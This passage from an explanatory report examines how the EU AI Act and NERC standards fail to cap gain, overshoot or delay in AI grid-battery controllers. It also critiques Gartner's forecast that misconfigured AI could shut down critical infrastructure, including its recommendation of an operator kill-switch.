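None of the three sets a maximum gain, overshoot or delay. The AI Act comes closest, because a developer could choose overshoot as a measure and 0.1 Hz as its threshold. But a developer who chose only average performance might miss the rare disaster. The Act's requirement for a safe state is sensible but hard to apply to a battery fleet, because neither full output nor zero output is always safe. The NERC tests are meant to confirm that access controls and similar protections still work, so a controller with a gain of 2.5 could pass them.

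Mondaq warns that NERC's requirements may be hard to meet when AI models change often or run with little human oversight. If each retraining counts as a change to the control system, a company that retrained daily, as the East China researchers advise, would have 365 changes a year to assess. Otherwise, the controller's response could change completely without any review. A company could avoid both problems by freezing the network and retraining it only when it has time to repeat the full set of tests.

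NERC's standards also leave out most home batteries and other small devices on local networks. No single home battery matters to the bulk grid, but 100,000 of them at 5 kW each total 500 MW, as much as a power station. Britain's rule requiring a random delay in car chargers addresses this kind of risk directly because it regulates the device.

### Gartner's forecast

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its main example is a power grid, where a badly configured model might over-react in the sense used here, mistaking demand for instability and cutting off whole regions unnecessarily.

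The announcement contains no data, method, probability or past case, and its grid example is hypothetical. The example starts from the claim that modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time, which is hard to reconcile with a survey in which only 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations. For the example to come true, a grid company would also have to let a predictive model disconnect customers, and the field trials in China gave models much less authority than that.

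The prediction could also come true without involving a power grid, because Gartner includes robots, drones and factory controls among the systems that might fail. Gartner doesn't define how much infrastructure has to stop, or for how long. It sells advice on these risks, and the announcement directs clients to a longer report.

The mechanism is still believable. Gartner analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be something like a flawed update or a misplaced decimal. Ordinary wrong settings stranded trains in Britain in 2019 and disconnected generators in Spain in 2025, and a learned controller also has settings that can be wrong, such as its limits, its measurement units and the version of the neural network it loads. Gartner recommends testing updates on a detailed simulation before deploying them, and monitoring that can reverse a bad change. Both would help with a misplaced decimal. Its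 most prominent recommendation is a "kill-switch" that only authorised operators can use, but this switch would be too slow for the fastest failures unless an automatic relay backed it up.
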